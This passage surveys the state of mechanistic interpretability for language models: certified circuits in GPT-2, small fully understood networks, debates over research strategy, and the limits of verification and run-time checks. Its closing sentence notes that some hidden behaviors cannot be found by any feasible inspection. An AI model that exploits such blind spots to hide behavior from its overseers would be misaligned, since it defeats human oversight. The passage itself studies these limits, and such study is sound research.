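Accounts of large language models so far cover single behaviors, such as line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the much smaller GPT-2, Anani and colleagues' certified circuits kept 12.9% of the connections for IOI and 1.0% for the greater-than task, with perfect accuracy on familiar prompts. These percentages don't measure how much of the model researchers can explain. An automatic search can select a connection without anyone knowing what it does, and a circuit that gives the right answers may still fail to reproduce most of the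 model's errors, as the original IOI circuit did.

The gap is much wider for complete accounts. The largest AlgZoo network that the center thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and GPT-2 small has nearly four million times as many. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as surprisingly difficult on networks with dozens to hundreds of weights.

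Researchers disagree about how to respond. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems where it can measure progress. The Alignment Research Center argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, and that this should become easy for networks with a few hundred weights before anyone expects it to work for networks with billions.

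Neither proofs over a whole input domain nor sample-free estimates of behavior are practical for large language models today. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models but expect them to improve. Certifying that a circuit search is stable is practical, taking about 2.4 times as much compute as a single search in Anani and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't bound any prediction. Training a large model dozens of times to compare the results would take far too much compute, but saving copies of the model during a single training run is feasible.

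The remaining sources of evidence are interventions, registered predictions and checks at run time. Huang and colleagues have already used counterfactual simulation on an eight-billion-parameter model, and testing registered predictions requires only an account of the mechanism and enough new inputs. With these methods, a researcher can measure how often an account's predictions hold on a particular kind of new input and watch for signs that the mechanism has changed. The researcher still can't put a limit on errors for untested kinds of input. Theoretical results also show that no feasible inspection can find certain hidden behaviors.
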